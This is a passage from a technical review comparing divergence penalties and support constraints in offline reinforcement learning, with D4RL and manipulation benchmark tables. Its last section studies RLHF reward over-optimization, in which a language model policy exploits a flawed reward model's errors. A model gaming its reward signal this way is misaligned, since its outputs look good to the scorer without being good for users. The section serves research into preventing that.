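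BRAC+ was tested on twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Six of the datasets each came from a single policy. Each of the other six contained either a mix of data from a medium-quality policy and an expert, or all the data a policy collected during training.

| Method | One policy | Several policies |
|---|---|---|
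| Imitation | 14.2 | 35.9 |
| BEAR | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| BRAC (better of two versions) | 34.0 | 28.9 |
| CQL | 39.1 | 65.6 |
| BRAC+ | 34.9 | 76.3 |

BRAC+ improved on BEAR by 63% on mixed data, which Zhang and colleagues credit to KL. But BRAC+ also changes how it estimates KL and adds a penalty on steep slopes in Q, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing KL. Their ablation is better evidence because it switched between KL and MMD on six datasets, with three runs each. The two performed about equally on two Hopper datasets, and KL was slightly ahead on two medium-quality ones. On the two that combined medium and expert data, KL was far ahead and MMD failed to beat imitation.

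The slope penalty also mattered, because without it Q-values diverged on three of the six datasets even though the policy stayed within its KL limit. One of these was the random Hopper data, where no action is really missing, so unseen actions can't fully explain the divergence. Limiting the policy's KL does not limit the value network's error on the few unusual actions that remain.

### Why the studies disagree

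The conflict between BEAR and BRAC probably comes from tuning. BRAC's noise-free datasets are the closest match to BEAR's medium-quality data, and on them KL outscored MMD on Hopper (2,774 to 2,291) and Walker2d (2,907 to 2,694), the two robots on which KL had failed in BEAR. BEAR's version adjusted the KL weight automatically, which was unstable. Wu and colleagues warn that reusing MMD's best settings for KL makes KL look worse than it is. However, they chose their own settings by running policies in the simulator, which a real offline project could not do. They also found that the learned Q-values could not identify good settings.

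More of the difference between BRAC and BRAC+ comes from the data. When a dataset contains only one way of acting in each state, almost any penalty that pulls the policy towards it works. When there are several, a penalty that averages them can pull the policy towards an action that isn't in the dataset.

KL has this problem too if the fitted behaviour policy is too simple. Levine and colleagues note that a single Gaussian fitted to several distinct behaviours averages them, and can then fail to keep the learned policy away from unseen actions. BEAR fitted a Gaussian squashed to the allowed range of actions, while BRAC+ used a generative model that can represent several behaviours at once. A fitted Gaussian can also become too narrow, as the robot references described earlier did, and the KL then explodes while MMD stays bounded. Some of the effects these studies attribute to the choice of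 divergence may therefore come from how they modelled the behaviour policy.

The D4RL scores fit this explanation. On Hopper data that combined medium and expert runs, imitation scored 111.9, BEAR 96.3, BRAC no more than 1.9 and BRAC+ 111.2. On the equivalent Walker2d data, BRAC scored about 80 and BEAR 40.1. Such a large reversal between two similar tasks makes a fixed ranking of divergences unlikely.

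### Better models of the data

If the fitted behaviour policy is the weak point, a more accurate one should help. Goo and Niekum (2022), in *Know Your Boundaries*, modelled the behaviour policy with a score-based generative model, a relative of diffusion models. Their method, ARQ, applies a support constraint directly, with no penalty for actions whose likelihood is above a threshold and an infinite penalty for the rest. In practice, ARQ draws 30 candidate actions for each state from the generative model, discards the unlikely ones and builds its value targets only from those left.

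Goo and Niekum compared ARQ with two widely used methods that avoid fitting a behaviour policy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that are more probable under the policy than in the data. Goo and Niekum write its penalty as a constant times (π/π_b − 1), where π_b is the behaviour policy. The average of π/π_b − 1 over the policy's own actions is the chi-squared divergence, so CQL in effect applies a chi-squared penalty to values. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates unrecorded actions and instead estimates what the better recorded actions achieved.

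The table gives average scores on six maze tasks and 11 datasets of robot-arm manipulation. Success in the maze tasks often requires joining parts of different recorded runs.

| Method | Mazes | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 17 | 64 |
| CQL | 51 | 26 |
| IQL | 63 | 31 |
| Generative model, with values of the behaviour policy | 36 | 68 |
| ARQ, acting through the generative model | 55 | 68 |
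| ARQ, with a separately trained policy | 69 | 60 |

On manipulation, CQL and IQL did much worse than plain imitation, so a chi-squared penalty in theory does not guarantee good results in practice. Goo and Niekum's methods beat both by a wide margin, but so did the version in the fourth row, which avoids most of the bootstrapping problem because it never evaluates the learned policy's own actions. Repeated value learning raised the score only on the mazes. Goo and Niekum conclude that most offline benchmarks can be solved without repeated value learning, which makes those benchmarks a weak test of methods designed to control its errors.

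Another approach varies the penalty's strength by state, as lineworld seemed to require. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) weakens the penalty in states that the learned policy visits more often than they appear in the data, and strengthens it in states visited less often. In lineworld this would loosen the penalty near the goal and tighten it behind the start. The method also drops the part of KL that rewards randomness and keeps only the average of −log π_b. If the behaviour policy is uniformly random, that average is the same for every policy, so always choosing the best action no longer increases the penalty. The method uses the behaviour policy's values throughout, which are easier to estimate because that policy never changes.

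### Where the question stands in 2025 and 2026

Recent work largely accepts the case for support constraints and focuses on how to enforce them. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the support constraint as generally considered the least restrictive option, since actions outside the support cannot be evaluated reliably. Some methods enforce it by estimating the probability of each action and applying a threshold. Others sample from a model of the behaviour policy and pick the sample with the highest value. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead maximises the total probability that the learned policy places inside the support. It models the support with a diffusion model and reports clear gains over earlier constraints on a variety of benchmarks.

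Divergence penalties are still in use. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes combining policy gradients with an imitation term as a widely used approach.

A third group of methods trains only on recorded actions. *PIQL* (2025), which adds a support constraint to implicit Q-learning, explains why this should keep the policy inside the data. These methods raise the probability of recorded actions, giving better ones more weight, and an action that never appears gets no weight. The argument is exact when the policy is a table of probabilities, but a Gaussian policy trained this way on the drivers who steered left and right would still put probability on going straight.

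Weighting recorded actions normally gives the same kind of solution as a KL penalty, in which common actions keep a head start. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes how a method named InAC removes it. With A for an action's advantage, InAC drops the factor π_b(a) from the KL solution and leaves

> π(a) proportional to exp( A(a)/β ), wherever π_b(a) is above zero

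InAC divides each recorded action's weight by its probability under the behaviour policy, which cancels the effect of how often the action appears. In lineworld, if the correct move has an advantage one point higher than the wrong one and β = 0.5, the KL policy makes the correct move 45% of the time and InAC makes it 88%. But an action with a probability of 10⁻⁶ gets a million times its normal weight when it appears, so any error in its estimated probability or value has a large effect.

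### Missing data and a wrong target

Offline methods usually treat the recorded rewards as correct. Their errors come from actions missing from the data, and trying those actions would correct the errors. In fine-tuning with a flawed reward model, the policy can try any number of responses, but the model will overrate the same exploit every time, so extra samples reinforce the mistake. However, the reward model scores a finished response directly, so its error need not build up through a chain of value estimates, as errors do in offline learning.

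Part of a reward model's error comes from missing data, and the offline results apply well to that part. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, treated the responses used to train the reward model as the offline dataset. They classified a language model's responses during RLHF as unsupported if they contained any token that this dataset would not produce in that context. They then paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the reward model ranked the pair the same way as a stronger model. The rankings matched 75.9% of the time for supported responses and 58.1% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses rose during training.

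Their method, BSPO, gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the others unpenalised. They report that it prevented overoptimization better than existing methods. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point even where the reward model is accurate, while BSPO lets it move anywhere the reward model has data. A softmax model gives every token a nonzero probability, so "unsupported" has to mean below some probability cutoff, which brings back the problem of choosing one. The accuracy gap may also overstate the effect of support, because unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had been exploiting the reward model's errors for longer.

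Support constraints do not correct the reward model's errors on supported responses. The reward model was wrong about nearly a quarter of the supported pairs, and a policy limited only by support can put all its probability on whichever supported response the reward model overrates most. If annotators often preferred confident wrong answers, those answers are well within the data's support, so the constraint does not exclude them.

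In lineworld, the behaviour policy was wrong 90% of the time and the reward was right, so penalising departures from common behaviour only hindered the learned policy. By contrast, when the reward is wrong and the reference policy is mostly trustworthy, a response's rarity is useful evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the reference gives a response that the reward overrates 10% of the time. A support constraint lets the policy give that response every time without penalty. For the same change, the KL penalty is 2.3 nats and the chi-squared penalty is 9.
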